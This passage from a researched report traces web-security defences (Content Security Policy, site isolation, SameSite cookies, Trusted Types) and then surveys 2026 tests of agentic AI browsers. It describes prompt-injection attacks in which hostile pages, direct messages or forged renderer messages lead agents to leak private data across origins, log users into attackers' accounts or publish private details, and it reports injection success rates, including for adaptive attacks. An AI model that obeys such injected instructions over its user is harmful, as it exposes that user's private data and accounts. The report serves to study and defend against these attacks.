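Nine years later, the exception for scripts in the page was still very common. The *Security* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac reports on a very large web crawl that HTTP Archive (2025) carried out in July of that year. In that crawl, 21.9% of sites used Content Security Policy, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Of the policies with a rule about scripts, 92% contained the exception and about 20% used a nonce. Browsers generally ignore the exception when a policy also has a nonce, so fewer than 92% of the rules were ineffective. Even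 if every policy with a nonce is left out, the exception would still apply in roughly 70% of the policies with script rules.

*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) has the newest figures. Helme has crawled the million most popular sites for about a decade and runs a company that sells reporting tools for Content Security Policies. The number of sites with such a policy rose from 1,365 in August 2015 to 170,057 in June 2026, or 20.8% of the 819,002 sites that responded. The exception appeared in 46.8% of the policies. HTTP Archive reports a much higher share because it counts only policies with a rule about scripts, whereas Helme counts all policies, including those that deal only with framing or encryption.

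Nonces appeared in 24.7% of the Content Security Policies Helme found, so about 5% of the responding sites had adopted the method that Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended ten years before. Some of those sites will have made other mistakes. Almost as many sites as had a policy (163,114) were still sending a header to control the browser's built-in cross-site scripting filter, which browsers have removed.

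The table compares the two headers across the four samples.

| Sample | Date | Framing header | Content Security Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| European sites (Chen and colleagues) | September 2015 | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| About 420 leading sites (Stock and colleagues) | 2016 | 53% | Just under 10% |
| All sites crawled by HTTP Archive | July 2025 | 30% | 21.9% |
| Sites responding among the top million (Helme) | June 2026 | 40% | 20.8% |

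The rows don't form a single trend because the samples differ. The framing header's apparent fall from 53% in 2016 to 30% in 2025 occurs only because the later sample includes many small sites. Among the 1,000 most popular sites, HTTP Archive found the header on 67%. Some sites have also replaced it with the framing rule in Content Security Policy, which these percentages don't count.

None of the crawlers logged in, and Helme's crawler requests only each site's homepage. This could make websites look less secure than they are, since an owner may put a strict policy on the account and payment pages, which attackers would most like to reach, and none on the homepage. Helme says that many of the company's customers do this.

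### Checks that developers can leave out

Some browser features come with a security check that the website's developer has to remember to use. For example, postMessage lets pages from different origins send each other messages. The browser includes the sender's origin with each message, and the receiving script should check it before acting on the message, but the browser delivers the message whether or not the script does this.

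Stock and colleagues found that 48.0% of the leading sites in the archive received such messages in 2016, and that 26.3% had at least one receiving script that never checked the sender. More than half of the sites that received messages had therefore left out the check somewhere, compared with less than a quarter in 2010. The proportion rose and fell in between, but developers clearly weren't getting better at checking senders as the feature became familiar.

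Many sites were careless in sending messages too. A page can specify the origin that should receive its message or use a wildcard that lets any origin receive it. In 2016, half of the leading sites used the wildcard at least once, or nearly four-fifths of those that sent messages.

A missing check isn't always dangerous, because the message may only change the height of an advertisement. Stock and colleagues cite an earlier investigation in which only 13 of 136 receiving scripts were exploitable. Their own test was also crude, since it counted a script as safe if it checked the sender's origin at all, even incorrectly. The figures are better evidence of developers' habits than of how many attacks would have worked.

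The history of Flash, a plug-in that once ran much of the web's video and games, suggests that these habits persist when the technology changes. A website could publish a file listing the other sites that Flash would let read its data. In 2008, about 7% of leading sites allowed every site to do so, although at most 3% had the kind of login that made this risky. The problem shrank as Flash disappeared, but Stock and colleagues observed that insecure use of postMessage, a newer tool, seemed to take its place. Counting only the Flash files would have shown a lasting improvement, even though developers were making much the same mistake with postMessage.

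They contrast this with cross-origin resource sharing, in which the browser stops one origin from reading another's replies unless the server allows it. If the request carries login cookies, the server must name the permitted origin rather than use a wildcard. A developer who forgets about security finds out because the feature doesn't work. Stock and colleagues recommend that new browser features work this way.

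Developers can still easily avoid optional protections. After Spectre, browser makers added the Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy header, which lets a page refuse to load content from other origins unless those origins have agreed to it. In 2025, less than 1% of sites sent this header. About 87% of the ones HTTP Archive found on mobile pages were set to permit everything, which has the same effect as not sending the header.

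Browsers also enforced the same-origin policy inconsistently. Schwenk, Niemietz and Mainka (2017), in *Same-Origin Policy*, ran 544 tests on each of ten browsers to see what a page and a document embedded in it could do to each other. The browsers behaved differently in about 23% of the tests. Barth's 2011 standard defines an origin exactly, but no formal specification covered these detailed access rules, so each browser maker had filled the gaps in its own way. Not all of the differences were security holes, but more than twenty years after Netscape introduced the policy, a developer who tested a site in one browser still could not be sure where the boundary lay in another.

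### Where the old weaknesses rank now

Cross-site scripting and request forgery still rank near the top of the best-known list of software weaknesses. The newest edition, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), puts cross-site scripting first for the second year in a row and request forgery third, up from fourth. SQL injection, the attack Willison compared prompt injection to, is second, although programmers have long known how to prevent it.

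The OWASP Top 10, published by a non-profit software security foundation, ranks broader groups of weaknesses. In the 2025 edition, cross-site scripting belongs to the injection group, which fell from third place in 2021 to fifth. Request forgery belongs to broken access control, which ranks first. These rankings are weak evidence about either class alone, because each group also contains many other kinds of flaw.

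MITRE's list draws on 39,080 published vulnerability records and scores each weakness by how often it occurs and how severe it is. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the number of records for cross-site scripting grew by more than 3,000 in a year, and the number for request forgery rose from 1,301 to 1,750. But the total number of records also grew, and more of the organisations that publish them had begun to classify the weaknesses themselves, so the increases could come largely from better classification and more thorough searching. The records also describe flaws in software products that many people install, so mistakes in a company's own private website code will usually not appear.

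Counting only flaws that attackers are known to have used gives a different ranking. MITRE made such a list from the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and cross-site scripting came tenth. Request forgery was not in the top ten, and the 2025 data contained no exploited cases of it, seven of cross-site scripting and twenty of operating-system command injection. The list is based on only 182 records, and MITRE warns that small changes in the data can alter the ranks. Still, cross-site scripting's fall from first place in the main list to tenth in this one is large enough to show that a high rank in the main list doesn't imply a comparable amount of harm.

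The two lists may both be right about request forgery. A record describes a flaw in a web application. Chrome's cookie default often makes attacks on such an application fail, but the flaw remains and is still recorded. That would explain why reports are increasing while known attacks are absent. However, the catalogue could easily miss these attacks, because a forged request looks almost the same as a genuine one in a server's logs, and victims may not notice it or be able to prove it. Neither list compares attacks before and after August 2020, so we can't tell from them how much Chrome's default reduced attacks.

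## Which browser defences worked in deployment

A defence is easier to judge when its maker counted the same kind of bug before and after turning it on. Google did this for site isolation in Chrome, which runs each site's pages in a separate operating-system process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google built it, how much overhead it added and which bugs remained, which is a more complete public record than most browser defences have.

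### How site isolation works

Chrome splits its work between processes. Renderer processes run websites' scripts and turn their code into visible pages. They have few privileges and can't open the user's files. The browser process has many more privileges, and renderers have to request things like cookies and saved passwords from it. Many browsers adopted a split like this in about 2009, mainly to stop malicious pages from installing software on the user's computer. It did much less to protect websites from each other. If a malicious page loaded a bank in a frame, both usually ran in the same renderer process, and only that process's checks kept them apart. An attacker who found a bug in the renderer could get past those checks and read the bank's page.

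With site isolation, the browser process identifies each document's site from its address. A malicious page and a bank's page belong to different sites, so the browser process gives them separate renderer processes and locks each renderer to its site. The operating system already stops one process from reading another's memory. A script on the malicious page therefore can't reach the bank's page, even if it has taken over its own renderer.

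Frames were the hardest part to build. Scripts on the outer page may still do a few things to a frame from another site, such as sending it a message, so the outer page's process keeps a placeholder for the frame. When a script sends a message to the placeholder, the browser process passes it to the process that holds the real document. Another process combines the two sites' images into what the user sees, because a renderer with access to the finished picture could read the other site's content, such as a bank balance. The find-in-page command also had to change, because no single renderer now holds all the text and the search must not reveal to one site whether a word appears in another.

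An attacker who controls a renderer can also make it send requests under a false identity, for example by requesting a bank's cookies as if it were running the bank's site. The browser process compares each request with the site to which it locked that renderer, and refuses if they differ. A normal renderer's own checks prevent it from ever making such a request, so the browser process can treat one as a sign of an attack and shut the renderer down.

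This leaves the data that a page can request directly. The same-origin policy lets a page display images from other sites, so a malicious page could request the bank's account data as though it were an image. Nothing would appear on the screen, but the data would already be in the memory of the attacker's process, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome tries to block such responses before they reach that process if they are in HTML, XML or JSON, the formats that websites mostly use for pages and data.

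Many servers label their files wrongly, so Chrome also checks that the beginning of each file matches its label. Blocking by label alone would have stopped 20% of responses, and some of those were scripts that websites needed. With the extra check, Chrome blocks less than 1%. But Chrome lets a file through whenever it can't confirm the format, unless the website has sent a header telling browsers to trust its labels.

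Website owners got much of this protection without doing anything. Before site isolation, the renderer enforced X-Frame-Options, the header against clickjacking, so an attacker who controlled a renderer could ignore it. The browser process now enforces the header. It also checks the sender's origin on messages between pages, so a receiving script that checks the origin sees the correct one.

### What the bug reports show

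Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy and read another origin's documents. Site isolation blocks these attacks by design if the documents belong to different sites. Chrome received nine reports of such bypasses in the six months before site isolation launched in mid-2018 and two in the six months after.

These counts are very small. If the rate of reports had stayed the same, a fall at least this steep would have happened by chance about once in thirty times. But nine doesn't seem to have been unusually high, since the 94 bugs over five years average a little over nine per half-year. The drop therefore probably wasn't just a return to normal after a bad spell.

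Reports can also fall while the number of bugs stays the same. Site isolation leaves the faulty code in the renderer but makes it less useful to an attacker, so researchers have less reason to search for it. Site isolation already made the two bugs reported after the launch harmless on desktop computers, but Google still wanted to hear about them because phones did not have the protection yet.

Better evidence came in January 2025, when researchers disclosed two attacks on Apple's processors, SLAP and FLOP. Both resemble Spectre, but *SLAP*, by Kim, Genkin and Yarom, exploits a different kind of guess, in which the processor predicts the memory address that a program will read next. Claburn reported in The Register that FLOP could work against Chrome, but only if the attacker's code was on the same site as its target. Without site isolation, Safari lacked this limit, so the same hardware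 flaw exposed much more in Safari than in Chrome. Chrome's engineers could not have planned for either attack, but they had assumed that a malicious script might read everything in its own process, and had moved other sites' data out of it.

Most of the bugs that remained after launch were at the edges of the new boundary. Some came from mistakes in assigning processes. For example, Chrome mishandled one kind of web address that refers to data in the computer's memory, which let an attacker get into the same process as a victim site until Google fixed it. Other attacks targeted data that Chrome had left outside the boundary. Images and videos from other sites still enter the process of the page that displays them, and 14 bugs let attackers steal them. Five more bugs leaked information between processes through timing, such as when a frame finished loading.

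Browser extensions caused a further problem because many had permission to fetch data from any site and could do so through scripts they added to ordinary web pages. The browser process couldn't distinguish these requests from an attacker's, so it had to allow both. Google then changed the rules for extensions, requiring developers to move these requests into a separate process.

Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* excludes cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and clickjacking from the attacks that site isolation is meant to stop. In those attacks the browser identifies each site correctly, and the attacker misuses something that the victim site or the user is allowed to do. The document also explains that the boundary surrounds sites rather than origins because some pages use an old feature, document.domain, to share content between subdomains, and separate processes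 for each origin would break them.

### From research browsers to desktops and phones

The idea of putting different parties' pages in separate processes was about ten years old when Chrome adopted it for all users. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers built several experimental browsers that did this, including OP, Gazelle and IBOS. These browsers isolated pages by origin, which is stricter than what Chrome does, but they could not run every website. Up to 13.4% of page loads changed their origin through document.domain. An ordinary browser could not risk breaking so many pages, so Google accepted a weaker boundary that it could ship.

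Building it took five years. About 350 people contributed, and they added or changed almost 450,000 lines of code. Google then introduced it to one group at a time.

| Chrome version | Year | What Chrome isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 2017 | Web pages from browser extensions |
| 63 | 2017 | Sites chosen by business administrators, or all sites for users who turned it on |
| 67 | 2018 | All sites, on desktop computers |
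| 77 | 2019 | Sites that users log in to, on Android devices with at least 2 GB of memory |

The early stages of deployment limited the damage from mistakes. Isolating extensions used the new code for frames but affected only about 1% of page loads. Businesses that tried the optional version reported at least 24 problems. At each stage, Google also started with a random share of users and compared them with a control group.

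In those comparisons, memory use rose less than laboratory tests had suggested. Reis and colleagues loaded individual pages in an otherwise empty browser, and one page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory than before. Among real users in October 2018, total memory use rose by only 9 to 13%. People usually have several tabs open, so frames from the same site can share a process, and each process holds less. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but median memory per process fell by half.

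Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Chrome limited the delay by starting the new process while it waited for the network and by keeping a spare process ready. Returning to an earlier page slowed down more, because the browser often has that page stored and so has no network wait during which to start the process. For the faster quarter of these visits, the typical time rose from 177 to 227 milliseconds, or 28%.

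Reis and colleagues report that Google accepted the 9 to 13% increase in memory use because Spectre was so serious and the alternatives were poor. Without Spectre, that increase might have kept site isolation optional for longer. On phones, which have less memory and fewer open pages that can share processes, Google protected only some sites.

Firefox finished its desktop rollout more than three years after Chrome, and Safari is further behind. According to WebKit's *Site Isolation*, developers of Safari's engine were on the second of three steps in January 2025. They had put sites in separate processes and were repairing the features that this broke, but had not yet dealt with the loss of speed. Most of the remaining bugs arose because code in one frame could no longer access another directly.

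The newest evidence suggests that WebKit's site isolation is still unfinished. In June 2026, WebKit's developers accepted a code change from Liu (2026) that lets them test the engine as if every user already had site isolation, which they would probably not need if every user did. The long announcement of Safari 27.0 by WebKit (2026) in September has no heading for site isolation, although Apple could have turned it on without giving it one. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns against Apple's ban on other browser engines on the iPhone, adds in *slap and flop apples lack of full site isolation* that the ban also prevented iPhone users from getting site isolation from another company.

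### Cookies that stay behind by default

Chrome's SameSite default, which withholds unlabelled cookies from most requests that come from other sites, succeeded in a more limited sense. Google introduced it and kept it on even though it broke websites. There is no before-and-after count of attacks to measure how much it helped.

Many of the broken websites let users log in through another company. SameSite Wiki explains that such logins often depend on one site submitting a form to another with the user's cookies attached. A shop might set a cookie and send the user to the login company, which sends the user back by submitting a form to the shop. Under the new default, that form would arrive without the cookie because it came from another site. Google therefore made its two-minute exception, which Chromium's *SameSite Updates* described in 2019 as temporary.

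Google gave website owners plenty of warning. It announced the change in May 2019, according to the Chromium Blog, and in October began testing it on half the users of two early versions of Chrome. It postponed the test in the more widely used beta version after users and businesses asked for more time. Ordinary users began to get the new default in the week of 17 February 2020. Two days later, a Microsoft manager estimated that it affected only about 1% of people with the newest version, Digiday's *The Rundown* reported.

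Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) attributed the April rollback to the pandemic. ITPro's *Gov.uk site among those broken by Firefox cookie changes* says that Google stopped after reports of broken websites. Both explanations may be right, since the change would have threatened essential services only if it broke websites. Google used the pause to contact more websites, according to Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020).

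Fifteen months passed between the first announcement of the new default and the date it was meant to reach all ordinary users. Businesses could still keep the old behaviour until at least July 2021, and Android apps that display web pages inside themselves got the new default only when their developers updated them for Android 12.

Mozilla had much more trouble with the same rule. In August 2020, *Changes to SameSite Cookie Behavior* (Conca, 2020) urged all website owners to test their sites. A British government website was among those that broke in test versions of Firefox. Mozilla turned the rule on for everyone in Firefox 96, in January 2022, after a final check found no new problems. Users soon reported that bank and university websites had stopped working. According to the discussion under t.matsuu's *Remove SameSite cookie related experimental features from about:preferences*, Mozilla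 had to disable the rule immediately.

A volunteer in that discussion pointed out that the same websites worked in Chrome and Edge, and that nobody yet knew why. The two-minute exception doesn't explain the difference, because Firefox had it too. tschuster wrote in *Disable sameSite=lax by default on Nightly* that there were other problems "even with Chrome's implementation", and switched the rule off in the test versions as well to "stop breaking sites" for their users. Mozilla later said under baku's original request that it had no plans to try again in 2025.

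This may be because website owners test mainly in Chrome and first fix whatever breaks there. If so, a defence that breaks websites is harder for a small browser to introduce. A bank has to fix its website if Chrome breaks it, but a small browser that breaks the same site will lose users to a larger one.

### Making unsafe code fail

Neither site isolation nor the cookie default stops cross-site scripting. The most promising defences against it change how developers build pages.

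A developer who inserts a user's comment directly into a page's code must remember to clean it first. Modern frameworks such as React and Angular automatically treat inserted text as text, so a script in a comment appears on the screen as harmless characters. Developers can still insert code, but they have to ask for it explicitly. In React, they use an option called dangerouslySetInnerHTML, which reviewers can easily search for.

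Trusted Types, which Chrome has supported since 2020, is a similar rule in the browser. Some browser functions turn text into part of the page, including any code the text contains. On a website that turns on Trusted Types, these functions reject ordinary text and accept only values from a few functions that the website's developers have approved. A developer who passes ordinary text by mistake will usually notice during testing, because the page doesn't work. Stock and colleagues recommended that new browser features fail in this way. Trusted Types also lets a security team review the approved functions carefully and spend less time on the rest of the code.

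Google uses both methods in its own products. Some of its tools reject unsafe code at compile time, and the company has reported that cross-site scripting became rare in applications built this way. This is good evidence that the method works, but Google controls its developers' tools and can pay developers to rewrite old code, and most website owners lack both advantages.

Like Content Security Policy, Trusted Types protects only the websites that turn it on, and older sites may need a lot of rewriting first. It doesn't cover mistakes in server-side code. Frameworks with built-in protection can spread more easily, because developers choose them to save work. They are probably the closest thing to a default defence against cross-site scripting, but they don't protect older pages unless someone rebuilds them.

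### Removing plug-ins

Browser makers can also remove a feature they can't make safe. Plug-ins such as Flash and Java ran inside web pages but had their own rules for network access, which is how Jackson and colleagues got around DNS pinning in 2007. Adobe announced in 2017 that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020, and the leading browsers had removed it by early 2021.

Removing Flash ended every attack that required it in an up-to-date browser, including attacks that nobody had discovered. Browsers could remove the plug-in because they had become able to play video and show animation themselves, so most websites no longer needed it. The owners of Flash content had more than three years to prepare, but many old games still stopped working.

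Attackers and developers adapted in ways that reduced the benefit of removing Flash. Reis and colleagues observed that attacks on the rendering engine were becoming more common as plug-ins disappeared. Stock and colleagues found that developers who had shared data too freely through Flash could make the same mistake with postMessage. Removing Flash clearly succeeded against attacks on Flash, but it is harder to say how much safer it made users overall.

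### Defences that disappointed

The filter against cross-site scripting that Microsoft introduced in Internet Explorer 8 seemed convenient because it was on by default and required nothing from website owners. Google built a similar one into Chrome. These filters compared the user's request with the returned page, and if the same script seemed to appear in both, they treated the script as one that an attacker had put in the link.

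Browsers' cross-site scripting filters guessed that a script had been injected if it also appeared in the page's address, and researchers kept finding attacks that the filters missed. The filters also broke some legitimate pages, because an address can contain text that belongs in the page anyway. Worse, an attacker could make a filter disable one of a website's own scripts, which might have been there for security. In some cases an attacker could detect whether a filter had reacted and so learn something about another site's page. Microsoft dropped its filter from Edge in 2018, and Google removed Chrome's in 2019.

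Browser makers first responded to Spectre by reducing the precision of their clocks, in some cases to a thousandth of a second, to hide the tiny delays that the attack depends on. Reis and colleagues explain that this wasn't enough because scripts can build their own clocks in many ways, and an attacker can magnify a delay until a coarse clock can measure it. Some of the attacks don't use the cache at all. The change also took useful features away from honest developers and affected applications including the design program AutoCAD.

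Browser makers also tried changing how they translated scripts into processor instructions, to stop the processor from accessing forbidden data when it ran instructions ahead of time. This slowed some programs by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack kept appearing. Site isolation was a stronger defence. Once it was on, Google removed these changes from desktop Chrome, which recovered some of the lost speed, and restored the precise clocks and shared memory that weaker defences had taken away.

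Relying on every developer to clean input, as CERT did in 2000, has fallen short for longer than any other defence. Suppose a website inserts user text in 1,000 places and its developers have a 99.9% chance of handling each one correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the website has a 63% chance of at least one security hole. Better training would lower that chance, but developers keep adding new places, which raises it.

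### What the successes have in common

The browser enforces site isolation and Chrome's cookie default outside the page that an attacker might control. Both are on unless someone turns them off, and their drawbacks are small enough for Google to leave them on. The safe frameworks are fairly similar. They run inside the website's own code, but an attacker's text can't change how they treat it, and they protect developers who use them unless those developers opt out.

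However, the script filters had all three features as well. The browser enforced them by default and they caused most websites no trouble, yet they still failed. They had to infer from a piece of text whether its author was malicious, and the attacker could keep rewriting the text until it got through. When a renderer requests the bank's cookies, the browser process can instead look up which site it locked that renderer to, and nothing the attacker writes can change the answer. Chrome's check on file formats also involves some guessing, which makes it one of the weaker parts of site isolation, but a wrong guess exposes only one file and leaves the separation between processes intact.

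What a defence takes away from the attacker also matters. Coarser clocks were on by default and enforced by the browser, but they left the secret data in the attacker's process and only made it harder to read. Site isolation removed most of that data, so it still helped seven years later, when researchers found new ways to read a process's memory.

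## Controlled tests of isolation in AI agents

A researcher can test the same-origin policy in an ordinary browser by having a script try to read another site's page and checking whether the browser blocks it. A given browser will do the same thing every time. Agents are harder to test because an attack can fail for two reasons. The software around the model may block the agent's access to the data, or the agent may have access but decline to follow the attacker's instruction. Several groups tested agents in 2026, and their results differ partly because some tests measured the software and others mainly measured the model.

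### Seven agentic browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out their theft from ChatGPT Atlas as part of a comparison of seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages with facts about an imaginary person called Alice. On the outer page Alice liked cats, and in a frame from another domain she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Similar pages tested whether the agents could read other tabs and whether they would type into forms.

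Atlas has two rows in the table because its Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages, behaved differently from its ordinary mode.

| Product | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Typed into a page when the user asked | Followed instructions on a test page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
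| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in a new mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Four products let the agent read frames from other origins and type into a page, the two abilities that the theft requires. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the user saw only as dots. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, could also run its own scripts inside any page or frame. The products that kept frames from the agent withheld even those from the same origin, which the same-origin policy would have allowed.

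A "yes" in this table is more reliable than a "no". Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a yes after a single success. They recorded a no if the agent never complied when they repeated the request at least three times in fresh chats, but that doesn't prove it was unable to. Firefox's limit is clearly in the software. When the user asks for a summary, Firefox writes a prompt that includes the outer page's text but not the frames, and the user can see this prompt in the chat. Copilot consistently answered as though the page had no frames, which suggests a software limit too, but the researchers could not see what Edge had sent it. Atlas in its ordinary mode may have relied on the model to leave frames out, because in early trials its summaries sometimes included a frame's text.

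The distinction matters most for the last column. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini could all type into the page, but their models' training led them to refuse when the page's instructions called for it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used only very simple instructions because they weren't trying to develop strong attacks. A cleverer attacker might get past these refusals.

Of the four products, the evidence is strongest against Atlas, where data moved from an inner frame to the outer page in one test and from the outer page to an inner frame in another. On the other three, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the access that such an attack needs but no working injection. They did get Claude for Chrome to follow instructions from a frame of another origin and change a page, though only after the user confirmed the action.

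Some agents keep a memory of past chats, which creates a weakness that requires no injection. When asked late in the experiments, Comet listed animals from several of the pages it had visited. A phishing site could use this memory to plant a false telephone number for a bank, and the agent might repeat the number weeks later with no record of where it came from.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. The demonstration used a simplified injection, but it did send the framed page's content to the attacker's server. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, later said that Perplexity had also declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. The university announced no fixes and said there was no clear way to solve the problems while keeping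 the browsers' capabilities.

### Tests that leave out the model's judgement

Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026) tested the software separately from the model in *Site Isolation is Dead*. They examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions with built-in agents, one of which had six million users. They assumed an attacker had already used a bug to take over the renderer process that displays the attacker's own page, which is the kind of attack site isolation is meant to contain.

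In these products, the agent runs in a separate process with more privileges than the renderers. But it needs the text of web pages, so each renderer can send it messages. Lee and colleagues found that a hijacked renderer could send a forged message containing a prompt, and the agent would treat it as the user's own request. The attacker could then have the agent do anything the user could have asked it to do, on any site. A second attack read stored conversations and account keys. All nine products were vulnerable.

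The agent mistakes the forged prompt for the user's words, so the attack works without making the model ignore its user. Better training against prompt injection would therefore do little here. A fairly conventional fix is for the software to check which process a prompt came from, much as Chrome's browser process checks which site it has locked a renderer to. This weakness could disappear long before prompt injection does.

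The attack also requires a serious browser bug. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers reported an average of at least one Chrome bug every two months that let an attacker run code in a renderer. Browser makers usually fix these bugs quickly, but many agentic browsers use Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, according to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026).

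### Old attacks in a new form

Trail of Bits, a security company, attacked several agentic browsers and published its results in January 2026. It divided the agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The first is the chat, which holds the conversation and the agent's working history. The second is the third-party servers that usually run the model. The third is the websites the user visits, where each origin should stay separate. The fourth is the external network, which covers everything else, including pages and documents from attackers.

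The agent's tools move data between these zones, and Trail of Bits named four ways in which this can go wrong:

- **Injection:** untrusted content enters the chat.
- **Context in:** private data from a website enters the chat.
- **Reverse context in:** something in the chat changes the user's state on a website or in the browser, for example by logging the user in.
- **Context out:** data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside.

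An injection alone can only mislead the user. In one test, an agent read a document with a false account of the first moon landing and repeated it as fact. Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site scripting through a link. If the agent can also send requests, the attacker can learn what is in the chat. Limiting the agent to approved websites didn't reliably prevent this.

Trail of Bits had an agent open another site where the user was logged in and pass on the private data it read there. The browser attached the user's cookies automatically, so Trail of Bits likens the attack to cross-site request forgery. The attack is worse than ordinary request forgery in that the agent can also read the site's reply and send it to the attacker.

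In another test, a hostile page caused the agent to log the user in to the attacker's account. The attacker would then be able to see anything the user entered while believing the account was their own.

In the closest parallel to stored cross-site scripting, the testers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing an injection. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent collected and leaked names of contacts or pieces of other messages. Like the Samy worm's script, the injection was on the website's own pages, so a rule that only compared origins would not have stopped the agent from reading the messages.

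Trail of Bits did not name the products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree when to publish. It also did not report how many attempts each attack took. Its tests are good evidence that the old data flows are possible again in several products, but they can't show which products are safer or whether a given attack usually works.

### How often data crosses an origin

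Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured success rates with a benchmark called SOPBench. The user first has the agent do something with private information on one page, such as a bank account or an email inbox. The user then gives the agent an ordinary task on a page from another origin, such as a discussion or a form. This second page contains an injected request for the private information. The agent can leak the information without returning to the first page because it is still in the agent's interaction history.

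A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes the exact targeted data into the second page. Partial or reworded leaks don't count, so the violation rates are probably slightly too low.

In one test, the violation rate was 100% even without an attacker. The second page displayed the private page in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and put the summary in a text box. In doing so, the agent copied private data across origins. This happened with all three models tested, but only in one browser, the open-source BrowserOS. It's also debatable whether the agent did anything wrong, since the user had asked for everything on the page. Wang and colleagues found no violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no injection, so the 100% rate doesn't mean that agents leak data every time people use them.

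With an injection on the second page, leak rates were high in every browser tested. ChatGPT Atlas, with GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each total combines fifty pairs of page types with three runs each, too few to estimate the rate for any single pair reliably. The totals still show that Atlas and Comet, whose makers had declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report, had a serious cross-origin problem in mid-2026. This time the data leaked through the agent's history, so a fix for frames alone would not have prevented it.

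Atlas leaked data into online forms far more often (29 of 30 runs) than into GitHub discussions (12 of 30). Perhaps a request for personal details looks more normal on a form, where people often enter them. An attacker can also control an entire form, but only a post or comment in a public discussion.

Wang and colleagues wrote those injections by hand. On the open-source browsers, they also used a second language model to rewrite each injection based on the agent's response. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the average rate on Reddit-style pages rose from about 20% to 54%.

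Counting transfers between origins measures harm only roughly. If a user asks an agent to send a friend the address from an order, data crosses between origins but nobody is harmed. Harm can also occur without such a transfer. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a test in which a hostile direct message told an agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into a public profile on the same social network. The agent did so in all 25 runs, and an origin check would have missed the leak because the data stayed within one origin.

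### Success rates of current models

Models have become much harder to hijack during 2026. When Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, controlled a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat reported this figure from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests, gives a single-attempt rate of 0.43% for the later Mythos Preview in the graphical setting, about one-fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6.

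The Decoder reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios in the model's system card. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a result of zero in 129 would still be reasonably compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them, and attackers can choose different ones.

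Independent tests on other models found higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when a fixed program did. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. A small model may do well on such a test partly because it fails to carry out the attacker's task.

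These figures are hard to compare across companies. Gray Swan tested a model named Beam with its automated attacker, Shade. Shade inserts an injection into one of 85 recorded agent sessions and replays the session from that point with the new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can behave unexpectedly when it continues a session recorded with a different model. It also says that Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. The attacks could therefore be less effective against other companies' models, which would make those models look safer than they are.

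### What repeated attempts do to a rate

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attempts evidently succeeded easily in some scenarios and always failed in others. Assuming independence overstates the risk in such cases, because further attempts mostly fail in the same hard scenarios.

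It can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested this on 1,024 tasks. They started with injections, most of which Perplexity's systems had found on real websites. If an injection failed, one model analyzed the agent's actions and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The last column of the table shows the formula's prediction from the original injection's success rate.

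| Model | Original injection | Within 64 adapted attempts | Prediction for 64 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
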